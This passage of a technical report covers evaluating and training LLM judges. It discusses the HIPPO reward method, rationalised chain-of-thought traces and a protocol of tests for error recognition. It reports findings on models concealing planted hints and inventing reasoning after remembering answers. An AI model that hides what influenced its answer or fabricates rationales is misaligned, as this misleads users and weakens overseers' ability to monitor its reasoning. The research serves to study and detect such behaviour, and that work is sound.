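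By this definition, a model also fails if it finds the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because the insertion has not changed the answer. But a good judge should do exactly that, so a test for judges should count explained corrections separately from silent ones.

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues did not include DPO in this comparison. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that, among answers that followed a planted hint, models concealed the hint more often after DPO than after SFT.

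### Hinted traces as bad examples

Con-J treats a trace written under a true hint as a good example, while HIPPO treats a similar trace as a bad one. Lin, Zhang and Feng designed HIPPO (*To Reason or to Fabricate*, 2026) for reinforcement learning on problems that a model has seen before. The model may remember the answer and invent the reasoning, and rewarding right answers encourages this.

1. The model attempts a problem from the ordinary prompt.
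2. The same model writes eight more traces for that problem, each after a reply that already begins with the correct answer.
3. A small language model compares each correct attempt with these eight traces and picks the one with the more rigorous reasoning. The researchers prompt this judge but do not train it.
4. An attempt that wins more than half its comparisons earns an extra reward of 0.25, on top of 1 for the right answer and 1 for the right format.

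Qwen2.5-7B was first fine-tuned on problems that would be used again later, most of them with answers but no reasoning, to imitate prior exposure. The table shows average accuracy after training on maths or medicine. Models trained on maths were tested on maths and general reasoning, and those trained on medicine were tested on medicine and biology.

| Training | Maths and general | Medicine and biology |
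|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Comparing natural traces with each other | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Hinted traces worked better for comparison than other natural traces. However, more than half of the medical gain over ordinary reinforcement learning came from one genetics test, whose scores are consistent with only 16 questions, each attempted four times.

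In one example, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was asked how to culture the cause of a child's violent cough. It misidentified the bacterium as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* but chose the right growth medium, and its trace included the false claim that laboratories use this medium for *Pseudomonas*. The HIPPO model correctly identified whooping cough, but its trace gave pertussis toxin as another name for pertactin, which is a different protein, so a trace that looks rigorous can still contain invented facts.

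Lin, Zhang and Feng also looked for signs that the answer came before the reasoning. With $K$ as the negative log-probability that the model assigns to a text, $A$ as the answer and $R$ as the reasoning, they computed

$$\hat\Delta = [K(A) + K(R \mid A)] - [K(R) + K(A \mid R)].$$

A positive value means that the model predicts the two texts better with the reasoning first. On the familiar problems, the value fell from 14.8 to 6.1 after SFT and to 0.9 after reinforcement learning. On other maths problems, it fell only from 13.7 to 4.3. The researchers conclude that about half of the traces on familiar problems had become rationalisations. A value near zero is weaker evidence than this conclusion implies, because the chain rule of probability makes the sums for the two orders equal for any consistent set of predictions. Zero therefore means only that the model predicts both orders equally well.

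HIPPO assumes that reasoning written after seeing an answer resembles reasoning written after remembering one. The failed transfer from instructed traces gives some reason to doubt this, but HIPPO could still help by rewarding careful reasoning in general. For verdict pairs, HIPPO suggests ranking a natural trace with the right verdict first, a true-hint trace second, and a false-hint trace last.

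### A protocol for trained judges

This report proposes the four tests below, though some of their parts come from earlier work. They are meant to show whether a judge has learned to recognise errors or only to take a stance. Each compares the trained judge with the same model before training.

Developers should first try the tests on a model with a known fault. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one trained by SFT on prompts that give the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning. Another useful control is a model trained to sound certain whatever the answer. A test that cannot distinguish these models from an ordinary one is unlikely to reveal much about a judge.

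#### Classifying the traces alone

Researchers can train a classifier to pick the chosen trace in each pair without the question or the proposed answer. They would first remove the verdicts and mask numbers and names, since a capable classifier could otherwise check any arithmetic quoted in the trace. They would then test the classifier on pairs from new questions.

If the classifier gets about 50% right, the tone and style of the pairs contain little usable information, so a judge that orders the pairs well is probably using the content of the answers. If the classifier gets 80% right, a shortcut exists, but the judge may not have used it. The judge's results on the pairs that the classifier got wrong can help show whether it did. A judge that relies only on style would get nearly all of these wrong too, whereas a judge that recognises errors should do about as well on them as on the rest.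 Getting nearly all of them wrong would support the stance hypothesis.

In a similar test, Angdembay and colleagues used a text classifier to separate instructed traces from unaided solutions. Its AUROC was 0.50 for Llama and 0.56 for Qwen, so true hints may change the wording very little. Arguments written under false hints could be easier to spot.

#### Swapping verdicts on matched answers

Collect a right and a wrong answer to each question, written by the same model and similar in length and layout. Attach both verdicts to both answers and compute the judge's log-odds for each answer $a$:

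$$s(a) = \log P(\text{right} \mid x, a) - \log P(\text{wrong} \mid x, a).$$

Here $x$ is the question. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the probability of each verdict is an average over many sampled traces. The invented values below are for the earlier coat problem, where £100 is right and £96 is wrong.

| Judge | $s$(£100) | $s$(£96) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
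| More lenient | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| More extreme | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Better at recognising errors | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |

The difference alone is misleading because it also grows when a judge becomes more extreme, as it may with a small $\beta$. A better measure is the share of matched pairs in which the right answer has the higher log-odds, which doesn't change if all the log-odds are uniformly shifted or rescaled. A rise in this share supports the knowledge hypothesis. If average log-odds move but the share stays the same, the judge's stance has changed.

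An insertion test can then check the judge's reasoning by starting its trace with a false argument in some runs and a sound one in others, and letting the judge continue. A judge that recognises errors should identify the flaws in false arguments and abandon them much more often than sound ones. A judge that has learned a stance would abandon both about equally often, whether it usually defers to the inserted argument or usually contradicts it.

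#### Training on natural pairs of equal size and coverage

Researchers can sample repeatedly from the ordinary prompt and keep only comparisons that produce both verdicts. For each comparison, they can build one natural pair and one hinted pair, then train one judge on the natural pairs and another on the hinted pairs with identical settings. This removes the differences in size and coverage that made Con-J's results hard to interpret.

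Testing both judges on unseen hinted and natural pairs can show what they have learned. If the hinted judge orders natural pairs as well as the natural judge does, induced traces teach something that applies to real mistakes. If it does well on hinted pairs but poorly on natural ones, it has learned to recognise hinted text, which supports the stance hypothesis.

Two more training runs would help explain any gain. The first would use the hinted pairs but assign the chosen and rejected labels at random. Any improvement that remained could not come from the verdicts. The second would add comparisons on which the model always gives the same verdict, and any further gain would measure the value of covering them.

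If two judges are about 80% accurate and make independent errors, reliably detecting a difference in accuracy as small as two points takes about 6,000 comparisons. It takes fewer if the judges tend to fail on the same ones. Several training runs per condition are also necessary, because training varies by chance.

#### Measuring calibration on new subjects and fresh answers

One test is to train the judge on one subject, such as maths, and measure its confidence on others, such as law or medicine. As in the earlier calibration experiments, a rise in AUROC on the other subjects supports the knowledge hypothesis, and a change in average confidence without a rise in AUROC supports the stance hypothesis.

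The next step is to have the model answer new questions and judge its own answers. It should see each answer both in its own turn and in the user's message, because models tend to be more confident in answers that appear as their own. If the AUROC rises only for other models' answers, the training has taught the model to recognize errors in those answers but not in its own.

The hardest version of the test uses questions that the model answers the same way every time, whether right or wrong. Repeated sampling cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because the model is equally consistent on both. Hinted pairs are meant to help with these consistent errors. A higher AUROC on these questions, in subjects outside the training data, would be strong evidence that the judge has learned to recognise mistakes it used to make every time.
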